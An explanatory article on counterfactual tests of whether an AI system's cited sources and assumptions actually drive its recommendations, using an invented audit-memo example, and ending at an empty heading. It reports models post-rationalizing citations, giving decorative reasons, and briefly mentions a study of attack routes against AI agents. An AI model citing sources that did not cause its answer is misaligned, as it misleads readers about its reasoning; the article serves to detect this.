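# Counterfactual tests of whether cited sources and stated assumptions drive an AI system's recommendations

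## What it means for a conclusion to depend on a source or an assumption

Counterfactual testing is a way to find out whether the sources and assumptions in AI-written advice influenced it. A tester changes one source or assumption in the material the AI system worked from, runs the system again, and checks whether the recommendation changes. Most published tests use short factual answers. The procedure can also be applied to documents that recommend a course of action, such as policy memos, but this is harder to do.

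These systems are large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to write text. A system that cites documents usually works by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component fetches documents that look relevant, the software places them in the model's input (its "context"), and the model writes an answer with markers pointing to them. But a model also retains a lot of information from training and can often answer without documents. A cited sentence may therefore come from the cited document or from training, and a reader cannot tell which from the answer alone.

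### Correct citations and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The model is given document 1, which states that Berlin is the capital, and document 2, which is about Berlin's night-life. It answers "Berlin" and cites document 1. The model may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then found a plausible source to cite, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases. Post-rationalization is sometimes visible, as when the model cites the night-life document merely because it contains the word "Berlin", but it can't be seen in the output when the cited document supports the answer.

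They separate two properties that earlier work had run together. Citation correctness means that the cited source supports the sentence that cites it. Citation faithfulness asks for more, and their definition has three conditions: the document is among those the model retrieved, it supports the statement, and it causally affected the statement. Every faithful citation is thus correct, but plenty of correct citations could be unfaithful. (Some papers use "faithfulness" for support alone, so anyone reading an evaluation has to check which property the researchers measured.)

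*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to write it. This distinction covers a case that the definition above leaves out, in which a model misreads a document and writes something false as a result. A corroborative method may find no source, because nothing supports the statement, but a contributive method would identify the misread document, which anyone auditing a strategic memo would want to know about.

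Checking whether a source supports an answer cannot settle whether the source caused it, because support is a relation between two texts. As *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) points out, if a different model had produced the same output, the same corroborating sources would still apply. Some systems write the answer first and search for supporting documents in a separate step, so their citations can be correct without showing where the answer came from.

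In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tried to measure how far support checks fall short. They replaced a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one, so that the version the model gave showed whether its answer came from memory or from the passages. They then tested whether an automatic verifier, a program trained to judge whether one text implies another, could tell the two kinds of answer apart. On all six models they tried, it did no better than chance. They attribute this to the models' tendency to choose citations that agree with what they have written. That explanation doesn't quite fit the set-up, because the edit had removed the remembered value from every passage and a good verifier should have detected the mismatch. Part of the failure therefore seems to come from a weak verifier. But support checks would fall short even with a better one, because in ordinary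 use nobody has edited the passages, and a remembered answer with a citation that agrees with it passes any support check.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) also provides some evidence about how citing works inside a model. The study ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then swapped internal activations between the two runs to see which swaps made a citation appear or vanish. The decision to cite depended heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name occurring in the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors, so citing may happen alongside answering without depending on it. The study tested only one model on questions about single facts, and larger systems may differ.

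### An invented example: the audit memo

In an invented case, a government asks an AI system whether to require outside audits of AI developers now (option A) or to wait a year (option B). The system writes a memo that recommends option A, cites eight sources (S1 to S8) and states four assumptions (A1 to A4). S2 and S5 report the same incident data. S7 is a survey of experts. A1 is the assumption that auditors can be staffed within six months.

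Suppose an official opens all eight sources and finds that each one supports the sentence it is cited for. This shows that the citations are correct, but not whether the system would still have recommended audits now without S7, or without any sources. A citation check also cannot test assumptions A1 to A4, because they have no sources.

### Dependence and the effect of an edit

A recommendation depends on a source or an assumption if changing that one input, with everything else held fixed, changes the recommendation. "Everything else" includes the question, the instructions, the other sources, the model and its settings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes a similar account of causation by Kevin McCain, in which, roughly, X causes Y if changing X would change Y in a regular way, setting aside any redundant causes.

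Holding the rest fixed takes care when the system searches and reads in many steps, because an early change can alter every later search. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from the search results at a single step and replays the agent from there, reusing the logged record of all earlier steps unchanged. If the system always gives the same output for the same input, anything the agent then does differently is due to the deletion. But most systems choose their words partly at random, so the same request can yield option A on one run and option B on the next.

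So a tester needs repeated runs on both sides, and the quantity of interest is a difference between two shares:

**Effect of an edit = (share of unedited runs that give the original recommendation) − (share of edited runs that give it)**

Suppose the system recommends option A in 18 of 20 runs on the original material. When the tester contradicts A1 by stating that staffing the auditors would take two years, the system recommends option A in 6 of 20 runs. The effect is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. When the tester removes S7 instead, the system recommends option A in 17 of 20 runs. That effect is 0.05, a difference of one run that could easily be chance. The effect can range from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the edit made the original recommendation more common.

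Subtracting the citation rate in unedited runs from the rate in edited runs is important because the edited runs alone can suggest an effect in the wrong direction. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) examines a test that pastes a few words of a model's answer into another passage and counts how often the model then cites that passage. In one version of the test, the model cited the passage between 79% and 90% of the time with the pasted words and 100% of the time without them, because this version used only passages that the model was already citing for something else. The pasted words had, if anything, reduced citing, although the edited runs alone would have suggested a large increase.

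Some researchers want a yes or no answer to whether a conclusion depends on each source. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) take cases where the model gives the answer that a piece of supplied information points to, then run the question four more times without that information. They label the information influential if the answer comes back at most once and non-influential if it comes back three or four times. If it comes back twice, they leave the case unscored. Information that only reinforces what the model would have answered anyway therefore counts as non-influential. Zhou and colleagues state explicitly that they measure dependence and not "internal reliance", meaning whatever the model does with the information on the way to its answer.

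Van Dort and Heuss base a serious objection on that gap. They argue that nobcan observe faithfulness from inputs and outputs, since a model can write the same text whether or not it used the document, and that researchers have to look inside the model. They are right about any single output. But a counterfactual test compares outputs under different inputs, and if the recommendation reliably flips when A1 changes, then A1 affected it by some route. The objection is stronger when the recommendation doesn't flip. Abbas and colleagues concede that a model might use a passage and still give the same answer after the passage is edited. Wallat and colleagues allow that after an edit to a document it had faithfully cited, a model might reach the same statement from other evidence or from memory. For someone deciding whether to act on a memo, dependence is probably more useful to know than faithfulness,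 because it bears on whether the advice would still stand without a given source.

### Necessary and sufficient sources

A source is necessary for a recommendation if removing it, and nothing else, changes the recommendation. It is sufficient if adding it produces the recommendation when the system would otherwise have recommended something else.

Suppose the audit memo's case for acting now rests on incident data that appear in both S2 and S5. If either source is removed, the data are still in the other, so the system still recommends option A. If both are removed, it recommends option B. Neither source is necessary, but each is sufficient without the other. This is called redundancy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a table that has four legs at the corners and a fifth in the center, where either the four or the one would keep it upright.

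*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) shows the difference between examples a solver needs and examples it can do without, using puzzles that ask the solver to work out an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. In a puzzle on Pali, one example contains the only occurrence of the word *hoti* ("is"), and deleting it makes two of the questions unanswerable. In a puzzle on Abawiri, deleting an example does no harm because the other examples cover the same material. A person can see which examples matter in puzzles like these, but can rarely see which sources or assumptions matter in a strategy memo.

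A1 shows a different pattern. If A1 is false and auditors cannot be staffed in time, requiring audits now makes little sense. That makes A1 a load-bearing assumption, one whose falsity should change the recommendation, and the test checks whether it does. But A1 alone gives no reason to want audits. It can be enough to produce the recommendation only when the incident data is also present, because whether an input is sufficient always depends on the other inputs.

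Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, put numbers on these ideas. Their probability of necessity, carried over to the memo, is the chance that a run which recommended option A with A1 in place would not have done so with A1 contradicted. Their probability of sufficiency is the chance that a run which failed to recommend option A with A1 contradicted would have recommended it with A1 restored. No one can observe the same run both ways, but the two shares set limits. Because the tester decides which runs get the edit, the comparison is free of confounding, and with shares of 0.90 and 0.30 (taken as exact, which 20 runs do not justify) the limits are:

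| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of necessity | 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67 | 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78 |
| Probability of sufficiency | 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86 | 0.70 / 0.70 = 1.00 |
| Probability of both together | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The effect of an edit has the same form as a risk difference in epidemiology, and it is a lower limit for the probability that the edited source or assumption is both necessary and sufficient for the recommendation. The true probability equals this lower limit if contradicting A1 never changes a run's recommendation from option B to option A. That seems plausible, but it is an assumption about the model and could be wrong.

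Because of its training, a system may recommend option A even with every source removed. No source is then necessary, and none can be shown to be sufficient, because no run gives a different recommendation for a source to change. Abbas and colleagues point out that removing a passage has little effect when other sources or the model's memory can supply the same claim, wherever the claim originally came from. Deletion therefore measures what a source adds to the other sources and the model's memory, not where a claim came from.

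### Influence, truth and good advice

A recommendation can depend on a false source. If the incident data behind S2 and S5 are wrong, the memo may still depend on them completely, and a counterfactual test would then show a large effect without revealing the error.

Influence also does not show that a source was a good ground for the conclusion. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) studies how reading a passage shortly before making a decision affects a model. All 48 reasoning traces inspected by hand used the passage to support a recommended action, 25 of them after an explicit caveat about the evidence. In one, the model noted that a passage on proofreading suggested a correlation and not a rule, then relied on it to justify publishing after a single proofread. The traces were not a random sample, so the proportion is not a reliable estimate of how often this happens, but they do show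 a model relying on evidence after noting its limits. In a more extreme example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, a man sees Sylvia, is rattled, spills his tea and scalds his leg. Seeing her helped cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not evidence for that belief.

Whether the advice is good is a separate question, and apparent support from sources can mislead people about it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician had been right and the system was wrong, physicians who saw no support in the citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one citation supported the system's answer kept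 theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so the study cannot show that the citations caused them to change their answers.

One might ask why the sources' influence on the system matters if the sources are sound. The official could read S1 to S8, find the case for audits convincing, and ignore how the system reached its recommendation. Epistemologists have a similar dispute about the difference between having a good reason for a belief and holding the belief for that reason. Keith Lehrer imagined a lawyer who believes his client is innocent only because of a card reading, but who has also found a valid argument for it. Lehrer thought the lawyer could know the client was innocent. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing because the lawyer's belief did not depend on the argument.

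Goldman's side seems stronger for advice. An official who reads and weighs all the evidence personally has little need for a recommendation. Most readers rely on one because they assume the system has weighed the evidence, and they expect the recommendation to change if the evidence does. If the experts surveyed in S7 reverse their view next spring, an official who thought the memo's recommendation depended on the survey will reopen the decision. An official who knew that removing S7 had not changed the recommendation would first want to find out what it had depended on.

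## Choosing what to test and what to run again

Before changing anything, a tester needs a list of the document's sources and assumptions, with the role each one plays in the argument and a prediction of what should happen if it changes. The tester also has to decide how much of the system to run again. A system that does its own searches may replace a missing source with another, so rerunning the whole system can give different results from rerunning only the writing.

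### Listing the sources and assumptions

The cited sources are easy to identify because the citations list them. If the system keeps a log, the tester should also include any documents it read but did not cite, since these can influence a recommendation too. Assumptions are harder to identify, and many do not appear in the text.

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method for this problem that RAND, a US policy research institute, developed for the US Army's long-range planning. It defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies a plan. Planners then look for the "load-bearing" assumptions, a term from Dewar's later book of the same title. An assumption about something important need not be load-bearing. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces and spent a lot of money preparing for that, but its plans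 would have stayed the same if it had fought alone. Its assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was load-bearing, because the plan was in serious trouble if they were not.

To find unwritten assumptions, Dewar and colleagues look at the choices in a plan and ask what must be true for each one to be right. Choices that give something up are more useful for this. Stressing offensive operations points to a belief about the world because the army gives up some defense, while promising high-quality soldiers usually involves no such trade-off and points to very little. The audit memo recommends outside audits, which make sense only if developers give outsiders enough access to find problems. If none of A1 to A4 mentions access, the tester should add it to the list as A5.

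Unstated assumptions may be the ones that matter most. In a draft of Army doctrine, Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. Of the nine they give as examples, they judged only the implicit ones to be arguably load-bearing. One document, judged by the people who developed the method, is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is a good reason to look beyond the assumptions a memo states. As an easy check, Dewar suggests showing the list to someone new with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of." He reports that this reveals some of the most critical unstated assumptions.

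Each item then needs a role, and four roles are enough for the audit memo. A reason supports the recommendation, and a condition must hold for the recommendation to make sense. A backup repeats what another source supplies. Background explains the subject without favoring either option.

US intelligence agencies ask their analysts for much of this information under *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) better known as ICD 203. Analysts should state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it fills a key gap in the information. They should explain what it would mean for their judgments if the assumption were wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators that would alter those judgments. ODNI also encourages them to explain which sources matter most to the key judgments. A memo that met this standard would contain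 a large part of the tester's list, but a statement that S7 matters most is a claim about influence that the test has to check.

### Writing down what should happen

Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) describes a procedure that is useful for making the predictions. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* has the analyst list the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence, including assumptions, down the side. The analyst then works along each row, asking how well that item fits each hypothesis. An item that fits all of them has no diagnostic value. A fever, for example, shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness.

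The same table works for recommendations if the options replace the hypotheses. Suppose S3 reports that companies use AI more every year. That may be a reason to have audits at some point, but it supports audits now and audits in a year about equally, so removing S3 should not change the recommendation.

Heuer's sixth step is to go back to the few items that drive the conclusion and consider what would follow if they were wrong or misleading. An analyst who has already read the material can do this counterfactual test only in their head, but an AI system can start again from an edited version. Heuer's last step is to name future events that would show things taking an unexpected course. Dewar calls such events signposts, and they are close to the indicators in ICD 203. A tester can edit the material to say that any of these events has already happened.

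For the audit memo, part of the list might look like this:

| Item | Role | Edit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: auditors available within six months | Condition | State that staffing takes two years | Large shift to option B |
| A1 | Condition | State that staffing takes three months | No shift away from option A |
| S2: incident data | Reason, with S5 as backup | Remove S2 | No change |
| S2 and S5 | Reason | Remove both | Large shift to option B |
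| S7: survey of experts | Minor reason | Remove S7 | Small shift to option B at most |
| S3: growth in AI use | Background | Remove S3 | No change |
| S4: how audits work | Background | Reword one paragraph | No change |

Without the last column, the tester could not tell a good result from a bad one. In the earlier example, removing S7 had an effect of 0.05. If the memo presents the survey as a minor reason, that is about what should happen. If the memo presents the survey as the main reason to act now, the same 0.05 suggests decorative reasoning, meaning stated reasons or sources that look like grounds for a conclusion but do not affect it. (It could also mean that another source makes the same case.)

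A change in the recommendation is just as hard to judge without a prediction. A large effect from contradicting A1 is a good sign, but a large effect from rewording S4 would mean that the system is reacting to something irrelevant. A tester who decides what to expect after seeing the results can explain away almost any result, for instance by claiming that S7 was never central or that the new wording of S4 sounded more cautious.

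The direction of the change matters because the measured effect of an edit depends only on how many runs give the original recommendation. The effect would be the same whether the other runs moved to option B or to a third option, such as having no audits at all, but only a move to option B would fit the memo's argument about staffing.

These predictions describe what should happen if the memo's stated reasons are its real ones, not what the model is expected to do, so some may well fail. Ideally, the person who writes them knows the subject and has not seen any reruns. Having two people write them separately also helps, because an edit is weak evidence if people disagree about what effect it should have.

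Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, give an example of how a rule fixed in advance can prevent a mistake. They asked which route most often delivers successful attacks on AI agents, and found that 84.9% of the successful attacks came through responses from services. But 84.6% of the test cases they could classify used that route, so the figure was almost no evidence about the agents. Before looking at any outcomes, they had decided to rank the routes only if at least three kinds remained after sorting. Only two remained, so they drew no conclusion about which route was most successful.

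### Why readers cannot pick the influential items by eye

Testing only the items that look influential would save effort but could miss others that matter, because there is some evidence that people are bad at spotting influential items. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) studied the step-by-step reasoning that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, wrote while solving 15 grade-school math problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new sentence had a different meaning, they counted the deleted one as influential. They turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words, so only the deletion could cause a change.

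Eighty people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, then answered 50 questions. Each question showed a target sentence and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which was influential. It also showed what the target became when that sentence was missing. Participants picked the influential sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. People with a technical background did no better, and neither did people who spent longer on a question. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time.

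This study measured effects on the content of a later sentence, not on the final answer. In one question, the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing a remark like that can change what a model writes next without changing its final answer. Accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen-3, so the difficulty depends partly on which model wrote the text. People might do better with the sources in a policy memo, where the outcome is a choice between options. Still, the study doesn't support choosing what to test just by reading the text. Heuer similarly reports that human analysts often discover that their judgments rest on very few factors rather than on the mass of information they thought was influencing them.

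The tests should therefore include items that look unimportant. With A5 added, the audit memo has 13 items. A tester probably has time to edit each one separately but not every combination, since there are 78 pairs alone. For a longer document, a reasonable plan is to test every item with a predicted effect and a random sample of the others.

If the list still has to shrink, Dewar gives priority to load-bearing assumptions that are also vulnerable, meaning that future events could plausibly overturn them. An official gains more from learning that the memo depends on a tight staffing schedule than from learning that it depends on the government still existing next year. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to keep an assumption when in doubt, and to cut one only with the authority of the organization's leaders. For the memo, that authority would rest with the official who has to act on it.

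### What to run again

Many of the systems that write strategic documents are deep research agents, which search for sources, read them and write a long cited report over many steps. A tester can rerun only the final writing step, with the documents frozen as the agent found them. The tester can also rerun the whole agent, either on a closed collection of documents or on the open web.

| Rerun | What stays fixed | What the effect of an edit measures | Main weakness |
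|---|---|---|---|
| Writing step only | The other documents and the agent's notes | The item's influence on the writing, given everything else the agent found | Misses influence through the search |
| Whole agent, closed collection | The rest of the collection and the search tool | The item's total influence, including through later searches | The collection may lack documents that the web would supply |
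| Whole agent, open web | The question and instructions | Whether the recommendation survives when the agent can replace the item | Results vary greatly even without an edit |

Suppose the agent read S7, a survey, early in its run, and S7 prompted the search that found S2. If the tester removes S7 and reruns only the writing step, S2 is still there, so the test misses the effect S7 had by leading the agent to S2. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe the effect this test does measure as a controlled direct effect, the influence of what the agent sees when everything else stays the same. To measure the total effect, the tester has to restart the agent from a point before it read S7. A writing-only test also needs care with the agent's notes, because if they summarize S7, its content still reaches the writing step after the document is removed.

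Freezing the documents makes the runs much more alike. *TaxoBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems find and organize material, ran every model three times. With fixed documents, scores on one measure had a standard deviation of at most 0.43 percentage points for all 12 models. The scores varied more when the systems did their own searching. These were quality scores, not recommendations, but steadier runs should make a small effect easier to detect.

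Restarting an agent partway through requires a saved copy of its state, and the copy may be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, then restored each one several times. In a version with controlled random numbers, the restored copies agreed with each other in all 24 cases. But they differed from the original run in 9 cases when the tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved copy did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once they saved that position too, every copy matched the original. No language model took part and the final scores never differed, so it is unclear how much such errors matter in practice.

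A tester who only compared the copies with each other would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend comparing an unedited restored run with the original run, and deciding beforehand how much disagreement to accept. Exact replay may be impossible with models that run on a provider's servers, in which case the tester has to compare how often each recommendation appears over many runs. The edited and unedited runs should start from the same restored state so that the comparison is fair even if the copy is imperfect, though the result may not apply to the memo the official received.

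A closed collection lets the agent search while the tester controls what it can find. For the audit memo, the collection could hold the eight cited sources, the documents the agent opened but did not cite, and everything else its searches returned. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) provides a ready-made collection for testing deep research agents, with supporting documents that people have checked and others chosen to mislead. It uses a fixed collection because live search services change in ways that researchers cannot see or control. *CORE* (2026) tests a search method on fixed collections for similar reasons, but acknowledges that they do not capture the changing and varied content of the open web. An edit to the collection is in place before the agent starts searching, so it can have a different effect from the same edit made just before the writing step.

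An agent working on the open web will behave differently even when it gets the same request twice. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep research agent an identical cybersecurity prompt ten times. A typical report cited 79 different web addresses. For each pair of reports, they divided the number of addresses that both cited by the number that at least one cited. The median was just over 0.01, so two reports that each cited 79 addresses would share only one or two. The overlap in the organizations, products and other names the reports mentioned was higher, at 0.12.

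Pykälä and Kaski tested only one system with one prompt, and different pages can support the same claim. They also did not measure whether the reports reached the same conclusions, which may be more stable than their citations. But other work finds similar variation. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports noticeably different results when the same search query is repeated after a short interval, and larger differences after a week. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) ran 739 questions ten times each through a company's document search system and found that the same question could lead to different searches and different answers.

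If the tester blocks S7 and reruns the agent on the web, the agent might not have cited S7 in that run even if it were available, or it might find a news story about the same survey. An unchanged recommendation then shows that the system can reach option A without that page, but not that S7 had no influence on the original memo. Contradicting a source is harder still, because the tester cannot edit other people's websites and the altered page would compete with accurate copies. So it usually makes sense to start with the writing step. If S7 has no effect there, a rerun on a closed collection can show whether it affected the recommendation through the search. Reruns on the open web are best kept for testing whether the system would give the same advice again.

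### Testing the search itself

A writing-only test cannot reveal that the frozen documents were a lopsided selection. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Search Shapes Conclusions* using a candidate pool, a set of documents fixed in advance as the evidence available on a question. Each document has a score from −1 to 1 that shows which side it supports and how strongly. The average score for the whole pool shows which way the available evidence leans, and the average for the documents the agent opened shows which way its reading leaned. The two can differ because early findings affect what the agent searches for next, which documents it opens and when it stops. Every citation in the report could be correct even if the agent read mostly one side.

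To measure what these decisions do, Xiao and colleagues intervened on two of them, using 200 questions from medical reviews. Either the agent or a random draw picked the documents, and either the agent decided when to stop or the search ran for ten rounds. They ran all four combinations three times with each of two models, which makes 200 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 4,800 searches. The effect of document selection is then a simple difference, with both searches running for ten rounds:

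**Effect of selection = (average score of documents opened when the agent picks) − (average score when a random draw picks)**

The effect of stopping is the corresponding difference between searches the agent ended and searches that ran for ten rounds, with documents picked at random in both. On a scale where 1 means repeated runs agree perfectly about which questions show large effects, selection scored about 0.68 and stopping about 0.10. Three runs per question therefore give moderate information about selection but very little about stopping.

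Xiao and colleagues also developed a correction for biased searches. The correction estimates the average for the whole pool from the documents the agent opened, giving more weight to those the agent was unlikely to open, and adds predicted scores for the rest. In a test on a public agent, the corrected estimate had 60.1% less error than a plain average of the documents read.

They prove that the same correction cannot be used to measure how much the search mattered by correcting two searches and comparing the results. Suppose the pool average is 0. An agent that sees supporting documents first reads documents that average +0.5, and one that sees opposing documents first reads documents that average −0.5. The order has changed the average of what the agent read by 1.0. A perfect correction moves both averages to 0, so the difference between them is 0 however much the order mattered. The same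 holds on average for any correction that recovers the pool average regardless of the search. In the 4,800 searches, the differences between corrected estimates had rank correlations of only 0.27 and 0.24 with the selection effects measured through the interventions.

The trial on the public agent also shows how much a small change can alter a run. Xiao and colleagues replaced only the agent's search tool, with one that searched a closed collection, and compared 108 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair began with the same query, but the search tool ranked supporting documents first in one and opposing documents first in the other. By the fourth search, the runs had issued different queries in 63.9% of the pairs and opened different sequences of documents in 75.0%.

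An official can check whether S1 to S8 are representative by comparing them with a candidate pool. To find out whether the agent's search decisions tilted the memo, a tester has to run new searches with those decisions changed. In their interventions, Xiao and colleagues measured the direction of the documents opened, not the conclusion of a finished report, so the tester would also have to give the writing model the documents from each search and count how often it recommends option A.

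## Removing a source

Deleting a source is the simplest edit a tester can make, because it needs no new text. Researchers call the method leave-one-out: take away one source, keep the others, and see how much the output changes. For the audit memo, with only the writing step rerun, the procedure is:

1. Run the writing step 20 times on the unedited material and count how often it recommends option A.
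2. Delete S7 from the documents, along with every trace of it in the agent's notes, summaries and outline.
3. Run the writing step 20 times on what is left.
4. Calculate the effect of the edit from the two counts.
5. Put S7 back and repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next source.

Eight sources take 180 runs, including the 20 unedited ones. (Asking the model which sources it could do without is much cheaper, but its answer is a claim that would itself need this test.)

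The traces in step 2 are easy to miss. Deep research agents often split the work among several models that pass notes to each other, and the notes can lose their citations. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which follows citation errors through three open-source systems, has a separate category for statements that rely on uncited material from an earlier step. Searching the notes for "S7" would therefore miss a sentence like "most experts favor early audits". The tester should search for the survey's findings as well as its name. As a check, someone who has not read S7 can try to work out from the edited material what the survey found.

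If another source quotes the survey, the tester must either leave the quotation in place, to test whether the memo depends on S7 as a document, or delete it too, to test whether the memo depends on what the survey found.

Deleting a passage can also change the meaning of the text around it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. Removing whole documents causes fewer problems of this kind, but the remaining notes may still refer to a deleted document as "the survey above". A placeholder is an alternative to deletion, but it signals to the model that something is missing.

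After a source is removed, the system should write the whole memo again, not just the line with the recommendation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the birth year, so removing the source may have no effect on the second sentence if the first remains. Likewise, a half-finished memo that already summarizes S7 would preserve S7's influence. *Tokengeist* (2026) handles this in conversations with AI agents by tracing influence back through earlier turns. One version blocks the model's attention to a source instead of deleting the text, which requires access to the model's internals.

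### Why removal needs a matched control

Removing S7 takes away its evidence, but it also shortens the input and moves the later documents closer to the start. Either of these side effects could change the recommendation. A matched control is an edit of the same size and kind that should not matter, used to measure the effect of editing itself. For S7, the tester could delete an equally long stretch of S4, which only explains how audits work.

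The effect of removing the source, minus the effect of the control, simplifies because the unedited runs cancel out:

**Net effect of removing a source = (share of control runs that give the original recommendation) − (share of runs without the source that do)**

In the earlier example, removing S7 reduced the number of runs recommending option A from 18 of 20 to 17. If the control also gives 17, the net effect of removing S7 is zero. The unedited runs are still useful because they show whether editing has any effect.

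Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *APTInvestBench*, built controls like this for AI agents that investigate simulated cyberattacks. The agents search computer logs and write a report that cites individual records. For each attack, Wang and colleagues chose one step and deleted enough records to break every combination they had listed as sufficient evidence of that step. In the control, they deleted the same number of background records from the same log source, in the same format and with similar times and sizes. The median difference in size was 2.9%, and the largest was 37.5%.

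They scored each report by the share of provable attack steps for which it cited enough evidence. Across eleven models, deleting the evidence for one step lowered the score on the remaining provable steps by 3.1 percentage points compared with the full logs. The control lowered it by 2.9 points. They also tested four agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. In those tests, the control lowered the score by 8.2 points and the targeted deletion lowered it by 0.9.

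Those figures cover slightly different sets of steps, so Wang and colleagues also compared the two deletions on identical steps. Individual models ranged from 12.5 points worse after the targeted deletion to 18.8 points better, and the average over the eleven models was close to zero. Without the control, a tester might have concluded that losing the evidence for one step makes agents worse at finding the others. Each comparison used one run per condition, so part of the change is probably variation between runs.

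A separate review of 56 reports checked whether they mentioned the targeted step. After its evidence was deleted, 21 of 28 reports left the step out, only three more than the 18 of 28 control reports that left it out with the evidence still in the logs. Seven reports still mentioned the step after the deletion. In four of these, at least part of the description was supported by records that the benchmark had not listed as evidence, so even a systematic deletion can miss some of the evidence.

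A control can match an edit in size but differ from it in other ways. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) hides copies of a fact in long documents and uses randomly chosen blocks as the control, but acknowledges that random blocks do not account for other context that shares the fact's key words. For example, S7 might define a term that other sources use. Removing S7 would remove that definition, and cutting a control passage from S4 would not reproduce the loss. Using two or three control passages shows how much the result depends on which one the tester picked.

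### When two sources carry the same evidence

S2 and S5 are redundant, because both report the same incident data. Suppose a new set of runs, 20 for each version of the material, gives these results:

| Material | Runs recommending option A | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 17 of 20 | 0.85 |
| Without S2 | 16 of 20 | 0.80 |
| Without S5 | 17 of 20 | 0.85 |
| Without S2 and S5 | 7 of 20 | 0.35 |

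The incident data matter a great deal, since removing both S2 and S5 has an effect of 0.50. Leave-one-out testing would understate their influence, because removing S2 alone has an effect of only 0.05 and removing S5 alone has none.

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the joint effect between the two sources. The calculation starts with only the other six sources, then adds the two one at a time to find how much each raises the share of runs recommending option A. A source's Shapley value is its average contribution over both orders.

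| Order | S2 adds | S5 adds |
|---|---|---|
| S2 first, then S5 | 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.50 | 0.85 − 0.85 = 0 |
| S5 first, then S2 | 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05 | 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.275 | 0.225 |

The two values add up to the joint effect of 0.50. The gap between them comes from a single run out of 20, which is far too little evidence to show that S2 matters more than S5.

Shapley values divide credit among sources, but they do not predict the result of a particular edit. Removing S2 from the memo changes the share by 0.05, although S2's Shapley value is 0.275. If the publisher withdraws S2 for reasons unrelated to the incident data, an official needs the figure of 0.05. If the incident data are wrong, S2 and S5 fail together and the relevant figure is 0.50. Wrong data seem the more serious risk here, so the tester should report the joint effect as well as the two Shapley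 values.

Leave-one-out can understate contributions even without duplicates. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measures how much each AI agent in a team contributes to the result. In one case, the reference scores for three roles were 3, 11 and 0, while leave-one-out gave 0, 8 and 0. The first role contributed only in combination with others, and leave-one-out did not detect that contribution. When every agent has an identical copy, leave-one-out fails completely because the copy can always replace the removed agent.

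Exact Shapley values require many runs because every combination of sources must be tested. Eight sources have 256 combinations, so 20 runs per combination makes 5,120 runs. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which calculates Shapley values for retrieved documents, notes that the calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents.

Removing a few well-chosen groups of sources is usually enough. The tester can start with S2 and S5, since the list of roles already marks S5 as a backup for S2, and then remove all the sources that support a given claim, whichever documents they are in. It is also worth doing 20 runs with all eight sources removed, to show what the model would recommend from its training alone.

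### Lower-cost methods for many sources

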